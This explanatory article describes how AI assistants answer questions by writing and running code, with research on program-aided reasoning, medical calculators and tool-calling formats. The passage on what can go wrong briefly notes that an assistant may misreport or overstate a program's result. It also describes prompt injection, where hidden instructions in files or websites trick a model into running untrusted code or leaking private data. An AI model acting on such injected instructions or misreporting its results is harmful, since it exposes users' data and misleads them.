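# Language models that answer requests by writing and running code

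## What happens when an assistant answers a question by running code?

A code-running assistant is an AI system that answers some requests by writing a short program, having ordinary software run it, and reporting the result in plain language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Le Chat can all work this way. A user uploads a spreadsheet or connects a database, types a question and reads a sentence or two in reply. The user may never look at the program that calculated the answer.

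### The software involved

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It calculates how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. The system then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the training text includes a great deal of computer code, the model can write a program in the same way it writes an email.

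An interpreter is an ordinary program, such as Python or a database engine, that carries out code exactly as written. It has no copy of the user's question, so if the code averages the wrong column, the interpreter still returns that average.

SQL is the standard language for getting information out of databases that store data in tables of rows and columns. An SQL query specifies which rows to keep and what to calculate from them, and the database engine returns the result. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into such a query.

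A language model can write a program but can't run it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To have a program run, the model makes a tool call, which is a request that other software carries out. The assistant's developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and a required input format for each, and the model writes its request in that format. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, the application looks up the temperature and sends back 25 degrees, and the model reports it in a sentence. In code execution, the tool is an interpreter and the input is a whole program.

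The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the harness. This is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its output, calls the tools and keeps the loop going until the task is finished. When people say that "the AI" worked out a figure, they mean a model, a harness and an interpreter together, and only the model is AI in the usual sense.

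### From question to answer

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks, "What was our average order value in November, leaving out refunds?" The shop's database has a table called `orders` with four rows.

| customer | amount | status | month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | paid | 2026-11 |
| A | 60 | paid | 2026-11 |
| B | 200 | refunded | 2026-11 |
| C | 80 | paid | 2026-11 |

The owner first decides what to ask and what to leave out, such as the year in this example. Before the request reaches the model, the harness adds material that the owner does not see, such as standing instructions, the list of tools and some description of the data. For uploaded files, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to identify the column names and data types, according to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a help page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. The harness assembles all this by fixed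 rules, so this step is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output.

The model usually decides whether to run code. Google Cloud's *Code execution* explains that once a developer has added the tool, the model decides when to use it. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists the kinds of request for which Claude runs code, including calculations with many steps, data analysis, simulations and any explicit instruction to compute something. Claude answers directly when the request involves simple arithmetic, well-known facts or easy unit conversions. Developers can overrule the model. OpenAI, for example, offers settings that force or prevent a tool call. Users can also explicitly ask for code, which Anthropic recommends in borderline cases. Without such a setting or request, one conversation may contain two figures that look alike, one computed by an interpreter and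 the other predicted by the model as text.

The owner's question needs the database, so the second step is the code. The model writes:

```sql
SELECT AVG(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND month = '2026-11';
```

The code takes the `orders` table, keeps the rows with the status "paid" from November 2026, and averages their amounts. If the owner had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT instead, the model would have written the same calculation in Python.

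Every line of the query settles something that the question left open. The model interpreted "November" as the most recent one, "order value" as the `amount` column, and "leaving out refunds" as keeping only orders marked "paid". That last choice is harmless in this table, but it would also drop "pending" orders if the shop recorded them. The owner made none of these choices, and the interpreter does not check them.

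The same question asked twice can produce two different programs, because the system picks each piece of text partly by chance. Often the programs differ only in layout or names, but sometimes they calculate different things. An operator can set the system to always pick the most probable piece, which removes most of the variation. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model can still change which piece it picks when two are almost equally probable.

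In the third step, the harness extracts the query from the model's output and passes it to the database engine. The engine drops customer B's row, adds 100, 60 and 80 to get 240, and divides by three. Given the same program and data, the engine will return the same value every time, as will another copy run by someone else. The exceptions are narrow. A program may draw random numbers or read the clock, or someone may have changed the table between runs.

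People decide, mostly in advance, which data the program can reach, how long it may run, whether a person must approve it first and which machine it runs on. In Aalto University's course material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, the application inspects and validates the model's request before executing anything, though how strict that check is depends on the developer. Anthropic runs the code itself when a developer uses its code execution tool, but the developer's own application runs the operating system commands that Claude issues through Anthropic's "bash" tool.

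The fourth step is the executed result, which is whatever the interpreter returned. Here it is the single value 80 (some database engines would print 80.0). It doesn't include the currency, the number of orders used to calculate it, or any mention of customer B. Other programs return tables, charts, files or error messages. Anthropic's tool returns the program's output, any error text and a return code, which is 0 for success and some other number for failure. Success here means only that the program ran to the end, so a query that averaged the wrong rows would also count as a success.

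The harness copies the result into the conversation, again by fixed rules. If the result is an error message, the model can rewrite the program and try again. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes models doing this until the code runs. The second, third and fourth steps may therefore repeat several times before the user sees anything.

The last step is the written answer. The harness sends the conversation back to the model, now with the 80 in it, and the model writes:

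> Your average order value in November 2026, leaving out refunded orders, was 80.

The model generates this sentence as it generated the query, piece by piece and with the same element of chance. In the ordinary design, no mechanism copies the number from the result into the sentence, so the model generates the digits "80" just as it generates the words around them. A model will usually get a single figure right when the result is in its context, but an error is possible, whereas the engine's division by three was deterministic. The model also selects what else to mention, such as that three orders went into the average or that it assumed the year.

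Developers receive data that separates what the model wrote from what the interpreter returned. In the sample in Google's *Code execution*, someone asks Gemini for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The response has separately labelled parts for the code, the result of running it and the model's text. The figure 5117 appears in both the interpreter's output and the model's closing sentence. If an application displays only the closing sentence, users can't see that the two match.

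### How the pattern developed

The first prototypes of computer systems that answered questions in ordinary language date from the late 1960s and early 1970s, long before language models existed. One of them, William Woods's Lunar, answered English questions about chemical analyses of the Moon rocks that Apollo 11 brought back. A later system, Chat-80, translated English questions into expressions in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and evaluated them against a database. The work was divided as in the example above, with one component translating the question and another computing the answer.

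Translating requests into queries was the hard part, and some of the difficulties had little to do with computing. If a manager asks for all applicants who live in California and Arizona, a person understands this to mean applicants from either state, but a literal query looks for applicants who live in both at once and finds nobody. Researchers were listing such cases by 1995. The early systems relied on hand-written rules of grammar and meaning, and each worked only on the subject its builders had prepared it for.

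Language models removed much of that preparation. In 2022 researchers had general-purpose models write short Python programs for mathematical problems and left the arithmetic to the interpreter, an approach called program-aided language models. A few months later, in March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that one of them gave the chatbot access to a Python interpreter. New Atlas described a sealed-off environment that had some disk space and lasted as long as the chat session.

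OpenAI opened this plugin, Code Interpreter, to all subscribers of the paid ChatGPT Plus service in July 2023. In the Fortune article *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master’*, Pastis (2023) reported that subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could use it to analyse uploaded files, draw charts and do mathematics. Users had to switch it on in their settings, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Search Engine Journal reproduced. OpenAI later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis, as Time noted.

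By late 2026 the paid experiment had become a standard part of the main assistants. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks in a notebook that keeps data and variables between steps. Claude's version is available on every plan, including the free one, and Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes it as on by default for individual users. It often produces a file, such as a spreadsheet with working formulas, a slide deck or a PDF. Le Chat runs Python on an uploaded table to answer a plain-language question, as Mistral AI's *Analyze data* shows. Google offers developers a tool for Gemini that runs only Python. OpenAI's developer tool is still called Code Interpreter, and its GPT-6 Astra model can also use it to crop and enlarge parts of an image.

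Two changes from autumn 2026 make the five-step sequence less strict. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 has been able since 7 October to begin its answer while it is still using tools and add findings as they come in, so the user may start reading before the last program has finished. A week earlier, OpenAI had introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computer. Such an agent may run many programs before anyone reads a report, and the report may cover all of them in a paragraph.

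### Where it can go wrong

The model may write the wrong program. Without the line about status, the query above would average all four orders and return 110. The database engine would raise no error, because the query is valid, and the owner would read a false number stated confidently. A wrong result presented as if it were right is a silent error. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match the user's intent, and advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. Many users may be unable to follow that advice fully, since they turn to an assistant because they do not read code.

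Even when the program is correct, the assistant can misreport its result. If the program returns 80, the assistant might write a different figure or attach 80 to the wrong month. It might also claim more than the program established, for example by writing "Your average order value rose to 80 in November" when no query covered October.

Running the code can also do harm, regardless of the answer it produces. An assistant that can look up orders in a database can also delete them if its database account allows it. Anthropic warns that someone other than the user can hide instructions in a file or on a website to trick Claude into running untrusted code or sending private data to an outsider, an attack called prompt injection. How much harm such an attack can do depends largely on the settings of the environment where the code runs, which differ even among one company's products. The container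 that Anthropic provides to developers has no internet access, while in the Claude apps Anthropic leaves network access on for individual users so that Claude can install extra software from approved sources.

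## What does an interpreter add to a language model?

An interpreter adds reliable calculation. A language model can often work out which steps a problem needs, but on its own it has to predict the result of each step as text, and some of those predictions are wrong. How much an interpreter helps depends on how well the model does arithmetic, the size of the numbers, the number of steps and whether the model can write a working program.

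### A correct plan with a wrong result

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, a question about a $140 bag with a 5% discount. Codex wrote that the buyer pays 95% of the price and correctly answered $133. When the price was $3,921,772.0722, it wrote the same reasoning but answered $3,730,654.0682, which is almost $5,000 too high.

Codex had to predict the digits of both answers. Its training text probably contained many calculations like 95% of 140, but almost certainly not 95% of 3,921,772.0722. For the larger number it had to rely on more general patterns, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. The plan is no harder, because "pay 95% of the price" applies to any price. Gao and colleagues compared Codex's reasoning on 25 pairs of questions that differed only in the size of a number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs,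 so large numbers seem to have caused errors mostly in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

Small error rates also compound over a long calculation. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 50 additions without a mistake. A model that is right 99.99% of the time would still have only about a 37% chance of adding up 10,000 orders correctly, if its errors were independent and it never caught one.

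Python multiplies numbers using a fixed procedure rather than predicting the answer. The procedure works as well for seven-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, apart from tiny rounding differences in some decimals.

### Program-aided language models

In 2022, the usual way to get better answers from a model was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in prose before answering. Gao and colleagues had the model write its reasoning as a program instead, and called the approach program-aided language models, or PAL.

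The prompt begins with a few worked examples, each pairing a question with a short program. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. The program is below. The notes after the # signs are not in the original.

```python
money_initial = 23                         # dollars at the start
bagels = 5                                 # number bought
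bagel_cost = 3                             # dollars per bagel
money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost          # total cost
money_left = money_initial - money_spent   # what remains
answer = money_left                        # the value to report
```

The example doesn't include the answer, 8. A new question follows the examples, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. The harness runs that program once in Python and takes the value of `answer` as the result, so the model does no arithmetic.

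When Gao and colleagues replaced variable names such as `money_spent` with single letters, the share of problems solved fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, lower than when the model reasoned in prose. Python treats both versions the same way, so the names must have been helping the model write the right program.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school-level word problems. Codex solved 19.7% when it had to answer immediately, 65.6% with reasoning in prose and 72.0% with PAL. The gain over prose was modest partly because the arithmetic was easy. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. The researchers therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. On this version, Codex solved 23.1% with prose reasoning and 61.2% with PAL.

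That gap of 38 points is probably somewhat too large. The researchers got most of the correct answers for GSM-Hard by putting the new numbers into programs that PAL had written for the original questions and rerunning them. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no mistakes, but the method still favours PAL. Some of the altered questions are also absurd, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, more than nine million of them red.

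To test whether the benefit came from writing a program or from running it, the researchers also had Codex write the program and then state the answer itself, without Python. It solved 23.2% of the GSM8K problems, barely more than with no reasoning. This was a harsh test, since the model had to go straight from the program to the answer without writing intermediate values.

Chen and colleagues published Program of Thoughts, a nearly identical method, shortly after PAL. They also tried a simpler fix, using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the model's prose. This raised Codex's GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, whereas full programs reached 71.6%. On FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports, where figures are often in the millions, programs raised the score from 40.4% to 64.5%.

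Chen and colleagues then examined 198 wrong answers on a similar financial test. None of the errors was an arithmetic mistake. In 47% of the answers the program used a wrong value from the report, in 33% it did the wrong calculation, and in 15% it did both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all.

### Questions that code can only partly answer

Both methods work only when a program can answer the whole question. Suppose someone asks how many sentences in a review are sarcastic. Python can count sentences, but nobody knows how to write a function that reliably recognises sarcasm.

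*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lets the model fill that gap. The model writes a program that may call functions that don't exist, such as `is_sarcastic`. Python runs every line it can. When a line fails, the software shows the model the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and the model predicts what the values should be after that line. Python then continues with those values. In the paper's short example, `+=` means "add to".

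| Line | Carried out by | Value of `answer` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")` | the model | 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | 2 |

Li and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 kinds of task ranging from arithmetic to recommending films. Chain of Code scored 84%, compared with 72% for reasoning in prose. Python alone scored 48%, because programs for many of the language tasks could not run. When the model simulated every line itself, it scored 57%, or 63% if it wrote down the variables' values as it went.

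Python adds up the model's judgements exactly, but the final count is only as good as the model's judgement of each sentence. Current assistants can divide the work the same way when a user asks how many of 500 customer comments complain about late delivery.

### How much does it help newer models?

The gain from running code has always varied from model to model. The table shows GSM8K scores for four OpenAI models. Gao and colleagues reported the scores for the three text-davinci models, and Chen and colleagues reported those for GPT-4, which they added to their paper later.

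| Method | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 26.5% | 46.9% | 65.3% | 92.0% |
| Program run by Python | 8.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 97.2% |

The oldest model did much better without code because the code it wrote was so poor. Once models could program, code helped, but they soon had little room to improve on these easy arithmetic problems. With code, GPT-4 gained only five points on GSM8K, but its score on the financial questions in FinQA rose from 58.2% to 74.0%.

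More recent studies have used harder problems. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between writing a program and running it, using 40 kinds of task that a fixed procedure can solve, such as sorting, long-number arithmetic and network problems. This time the model could work through its own program in writing before answering, which removes the main weakness of the 2022 test. The average scores were 17.2% for reasoning in prose, 17.4% for programs that the model worked through itself and 48.8% for the same programs run by Python. Writing the solution as code therefore made almost no difference unless Python ran it. The gap widened as the problems got harder. However, the six models were mostly small or old, and included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

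Stronger models can use the interpreter less often. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports results for two open models on competition mathematics with Python available. Both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of the competition problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 66.4%, yet their scores were close on all three contests tested. MiniMax-M2.7 evidently needed no code for many problems, although its score could still be lower without Python.

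Code can also make answers worse. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two open models on multiple-choice questions about time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as daily sales. The models either saw the raw numbers, queried them through Python, or did both. On one set of 746 questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.3% with the raw numbers alone and 70.4% with code alone. Qwen3-Next-80B, which was weaker at programming, scored 63.5% with the raw numbers but 56.4% with code. Both models did best with the numbers and code together, scoring 78.0% and 68.1% respectively.

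The researchers looked for the causes of the errors by having GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models they were testing, classify all the answers. Models given only raw numbers tended to lack a workable method. Models with code often chose a suitable statistical test and then misread its result. A model that is also given the numbers may detect when a test result looks wrong. Part of the advantage of code for GPT-OSS-120B came from shorter reasoning. Its reasoning over raw numbers was more than three times as long, and 26.8% of those answers were cut off by the length limit.

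None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much an interpreter helps those models on a given kind of question. It probably helps little with short sums by now. For large amounts of data, an interpreter is useful almost regardless of how good the model is at arithmetic. Even a model that never made a mistake would have to read 100,000 orders into its context and write out the calculation, while a database engine can add them up in a fraction of a second.

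### Clinical calculators

Doctors use fixed formulas and scoring rules, known as clinical calculators, to turn a patient's measurements into an estimate or a risk score. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for example, estimates how well the kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, which can affect the dose of a drug. For a man, with age in years, weight in kilograms and blood creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, the formula is:

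clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For a 50-year-old man who weighs 96 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.25 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates a creatinine clearance of 96 millilitres per minute. Some versions of the formula use the ideal weight for the patient's height instead of his actual weight. If his ideal weight is 72 kg, the result is 72 millilitres per minute. Python will calculate either figure exactly, but someone has to decide which weight to use.

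*MedCalc-Bench*, a test of 55 medical calculators, requires a model to know the formula, find the right values in a long patient note, and do the arithmetic. An interpreter takes over only the arithmetic.

Goodell and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) found that ChatGPT without tools gave wrong answers in about a third of trials across 48 calculation tasks, according to *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). They also compared assistants that could look up reference material, run their own code or use a ready-made calculator for each task. The ready-made calculators worked best, cutting wrong answers from 88% to 16% for assistants built on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for those built on GPT models, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*.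 A ready-made calculator already contains the formula, which an assistant with only a code interpreter has to supply itself.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues isolated the effect of the interpreter more carefully. For 1,100 cases, they gave two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 the whole patient note, the correct formula and the correct values. The models did the arithmetic themselves in one condition and wrote a Python program in another. In a third condition, the models wrote a program from the note alone, so they had to recall the formula and find the values themselves.

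| Given to the model | Arithmetic by | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, formula and values | the model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Note, formula and values | Python | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Note only | Python | 28.0% | 44.7% |

The interpreter raised the larger Qwen model's score by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 14.6. The smaller Qwen model gained 3 points, which could be due to chance. Mistral-7B, another small model, did worse with code than without it. Removing the formula and the values lowered both Qwen models' scores by more than 45 points, far more than the interpreter had added. Errors in that condition included using a heart rate in place of a breathing rate and using the wrong body weight in the Cockcroft–Gault formula. These models date from 2024, and newer ones should recall formulas better.

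The same researchers compared the programs with 22 handwritten calculators. With the correct values, the calculators were right in all 440 cases they covered, compared with 98.6% for the larger model's programs. The calculators gave no answer in the other 660 cases. The researchers recommend using a verified calculator where one exists and a generated program otherwise.

Supplying the formula also made the biggest difference in Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026). The mid-range model GLM-4.6V rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's specification. It had access to Python in both conditions, so the interpreter doesn't explain the increase. With further guidance, GLM-4.6V still got 198 cases wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe gave these to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model with search and other tools, and it solved 140 of them. He estimated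 that the stronger model would score between 94.7% and 97.4% on the whole test, assuming it would also solve everything GLM-4.6V had solved.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, divided the work between two models. GPT-5.5 used published rules to write a Python calculator for each of the 55 formulas, and the researchers' software tested each calculator on eight known cases and sent errors back for repair. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the purpose, then extracted the values from each note, and the calculator computed the answer. The system got 86.7% of the cases right, 17 points more than Qwen3-8B trained to do the whole task in a single response and 24 points more than the best result from prompting a model with one worked example.

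The small model extracted 97.5% of the individual values correctly, but a calculator in this test needs about six values on average. If errors were independent, all six would be right only about 86% of the time, which is close to the 86.7% figure. Errors compounded in reading values from the notes, instead of in the arithmetic as they do when a model works through a long sum in prose.

Before a calculator can be run, someone has to choose the right one. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, asked nine models which calculator suited a given patient. On a sample of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, was right 66.0% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. o1 is now an old model, but an interpreter would not have corrected its choices.

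### Exact execution of the wrong program

Gao and colleagues describe the interpreter's part of the work as "correct by construction, given the right program". Python runs a faulty program as exactly as a sound one, so the answer can still be wrong if the model writes the wrong program. *AgentMD*, for example, is a system that used a language model to write more than 2,000 medical risk calculators from research abstracts. In a sample of 100 calculators, the programs passed 91.6% of the tests that checked their results.

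Programs written by people fail in this way too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the code that produced MedCalc-Bench's official answers. One calculator adds up points for a patient's existing illnesses, but its code looked for an entry called `liver_diease` instead of `liver_disease`. Python raised no error, and every patient with liver disease got zero points for it. The wrong totals became official answers, so a model that calculated the score correctly would have lost marks.

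## How does the model write, run and repair its code?

A model's first program often fails. The model may have guessed a column name wrong, or the file may contain dates in an unusual format. Current assistants therefore work in a loop. After each run, the harness adds the output or error message to the model's context (the text it receives as input). The model then writes more code or an answer.

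### A failed query and its repair

The harness has to detect where a tool call begins and ends in the model's output. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, a September 2025 blog post from the internet company Cloudflare, describes the usual method. Developers train the model to put special markers, which have no equivalent in ordinary text, before and after each call. At the closing marker, the harness pauses the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context between another pair of markers. The model then continues.

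Suppose the shop owner asks for the average order value in November again, but this time the harness has given the model only the name of the table, `orders`, and not its columns. The model guesses:

```sql
SELECT AVG(order_total)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND month = '2026-11';
```

SQLite, a widely used database engine, would return an error message instead of a number:

```
no such column: order_total
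```

With this message in its context, the model runs a second query to list the table's columns and finds one called `amount`. It then reruns the first query with `amount` in place of `order_total`. The engine returns 80, and the model writes its answer. The owner may see only that answer, although the model ran three queries to produce it.

The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer without another tool call. The harness can also end it, for example after a fixed number of runs.

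### Memory and limits

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes the instructions the company used when it began training one of its open models to combine reasoning with Python. In one set, the code runs in a Jupyter notebook, each run can last up to 120 seconds, and the user does not see the code. In another, the model may run code at most 20 times, and it should start using Python early, prefer code to reasoning in words wherever possible, and stop once it has the answer.

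A Jupyter notebook runs code in separate blocks that share one memory. If the first block loads a large file, later blocks can use the data without loading it again. However, a change in one block also affects every later block:

```python
# First question: what is the average value of paid orders?
orders = orders[orders["status"] == "paid"]
orders["amount"].mean()    # 80.0

# Later question: how many orders are in the file?
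len(orders)                # 3, although the file has 4
```

The mistake is in the first block, which replaced the full table with the paid orders. The last line is correct code, so someone who checked only that line would miss the mistake.

How long this memory lasts depends on the product and its settings. Developers who use Anthropic's tool can reuse a container for up to 30 days and keep their files, and in newer versions their variables too. If they don't reuse one, each request starts in a new container. Time limits also vary. Anthropic stops a block of Python after 90 seconds when the code can call other tools, while Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* gives a limit of 30 seconds.

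DeepSeek's model keeps its written reasoning in the context while it runs code. When the user sends a new message, the model loses that reasoning but keeps the code and results, so its context shows what it ran earlier but not why it chose that method.

The context can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In tests of tool use, DeepSeek-V3.2 often rechecked its work so many times that it exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens. Printing a large table can also fill the context, so many harnesses shorten long output, and Anthropic's tool returns an error if the output is too large. Pandas, the standard Python library for tables, normally prints only the first and last five rows of a long table. The program still calculates with every row, so a wrong value in row 5,000 can distort an average without appearing in the model's context.

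### Code instead of single tool calls

Models usually write their tool calls in JSON, a text format for labelled values. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that models write Python for every action instead. In their approach, CodeAct, each tool is a function that the model's program can call.

Python's advantage over JSON comes mainly from loops and variables. Suppose an assistant has a tool that looks up one supplier's price, and the user wants the cheapest of ten suppliers. With JSON, the model must write ten requests, read ten results and compare them itself. With Python, it can write one loop that calls the tool ten times, stores the prices in a variable and selects the lowest. The model writes less, and Python copies and compares the prices exactly.

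Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually required several tools, in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. For five of the models, the table shows the share of tasks solved with each format. "Text" means a fixed format of plain words.

| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
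| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as "up to 20%", meaning percentage points. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored 20.7 points higher with Python than with the next best format, and GPT-3.5 gained slightly more. GPT-4 also needed fewer rounds of the loop, averaging 5.5 with Python and 7.6 with JSON.

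Python was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. That count slightly overstates the evidence because it includes a model that solved no tasks in any format. The result is clearer for the nine commercial models, seven of which did best with Python.

A second test supports the explanation about loops and variables. When each task required only one tool call, so loops and variables could not help, GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%).

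Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared tool calls written in Python with tool calls written in JSON for 14 newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 309 tasks from a standard benchmark and checked whether the models made the right calls. Eleven models did at least as well with Python as with JSON, but the gains were mostly modest. The five Claude models gained between 0 and 6.5 points. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with Python, but its JSON score was unusually low, since the much older GPT-4o scored 81.9% with JSON.

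GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored about 20 to 27 points lower with Python. They often wrote `\n`, a code for a line break, instead of starting a new line, so Python rejected the program. The test counted any such error as a failure and allowed no second attempt. In an ordinary loop, the models would have seen the error message and could have tried again.

Python was more reliable than JSON for very large batches of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving out calls in JSON when a task required about 70, but with Python it made all 100 calls in the largest task.

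### Programs that call other tools

Many assistants now connect to email, file storage and company databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. With ordinary tool calls, these connections can use a lot of tokens, which companies charge for. The harness usually puts a description of every available tool into the context before the model reads the request. Every result also passes through the model, even if the model only has to copy it into the next call.

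Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of a user who wants to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make a copying mistake. If the model writes a program instead, the program stores the transcript in a variable and passes it to Salesforce.

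Anthropic added a built-in version of this method for developers later that month, and calls it programmatic tool calling. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, someone asks which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget for the third quarter. This is a simplified version of the program:

```python
over_budget = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
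    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in expenses)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if total > limit:
        over_budget.append((person["name"], total, limit))
print(over_budget)
```

Whenever the program calls a function such as `get_expenses`, it pauses until the developer's application looks up the data and sends it back. The expense records contain more than 2,000 lines, but the model receives only what the program's last line prints, two or three names with their totals and limits.

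Cloudflare's Code Mode, which Varda and Pai introduced two months earlier, works similarly. It converts the descriptions of MCP tools into functions in TypeScript, a common web programming language, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Only the code's printed output returns to the model. Carey's *Code Mode*, a follow-up from early 2026, describes a version that covers more than 2,500 operations on Cloudflare's own services. The model writes code to search the list of operations, so the full list never enters its context. Code Mode has been on by default since March 2026 in the product companies use to manage several MCP connections, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

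The reported savings vary widely:

| Use | Ordinary calls | Code | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with Google Drive and Salesforce | 150,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 98.7% | Anthropic |
| Complex research tasks, on average | 43,588 tokens | 27,297 tokens | 37% | Anthropic |
| Descriptions of Cloudflare's operations | 1,170,000 tokens | about 1,000 tokens | 99.9% | Carey |

The two largest reductions come mostly from leaving out unneeded tool descriptions. They apply to assistants with very many tools, and the first is an illustration rather than an average over real tasks. The 37% figure is more representative of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current guide for developers, reports a similar saving of about 38% in input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On simulated customer-service tasks, where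 the model made only one or two calls at a time, the method cost about 8% more.

### What the model no longer sees

The travel-budget program adds up everything that `get_expenses` returns and compares the total with the travel limit. If the expense system also records other purchases, such as laptops, the program will count those as travel. A model might detect a laptop among the flights and hotels if it read the 2,000 lines, but it can't if it receives only three names and totals, unless it writes code to look for such items.

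In the time-series tests by Rechtorík and colleagues, both models did best when they had the raw numbers as well as code. Anthropic likewise advises against programmatic tool calling for tasks where the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results. A simple compromise is to have the program print a few sample rows and the number of records along with the final result.

People who check the work later by reading only the model's context can see the program and its final output, but not the data that passed between the tools. In Anthropic's design, the developer's application handles every tool call and result, so it can log them all, as Anthropic recommends. The log also helps catch errors, because software that checks only the program's return code can miss them. If a tool takes longer than about four minutes to respond, the program receives a timeout error, but in Anthropic's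 sample the return code is still 0, which indicates success.

Keeping data out of the model's context can also be useful. For example, code can copy customers' phone numbers from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model receiving them.

Users may not know that an assistant is running code to answer them. Claude, for example, can run code to filter web pages before it reads them, and it then bases its answer on the passages the code selected. On two tests of web research, this filtering improved the performance of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*.

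### What an error message can repair

Error messages are most useful when they identify a specific fault, such as a missing bracket, an undefined variable or a column that doesn't exist. In a study of questions about a Chicago crime database, a retry step repaired all 160 queries that had failed. *CoLLM* (2026) describes a system that writes analysis code for particle physics. When a program fails, the system sends the model the error and the code with numbered lines, and most programs run after one or two corrections.

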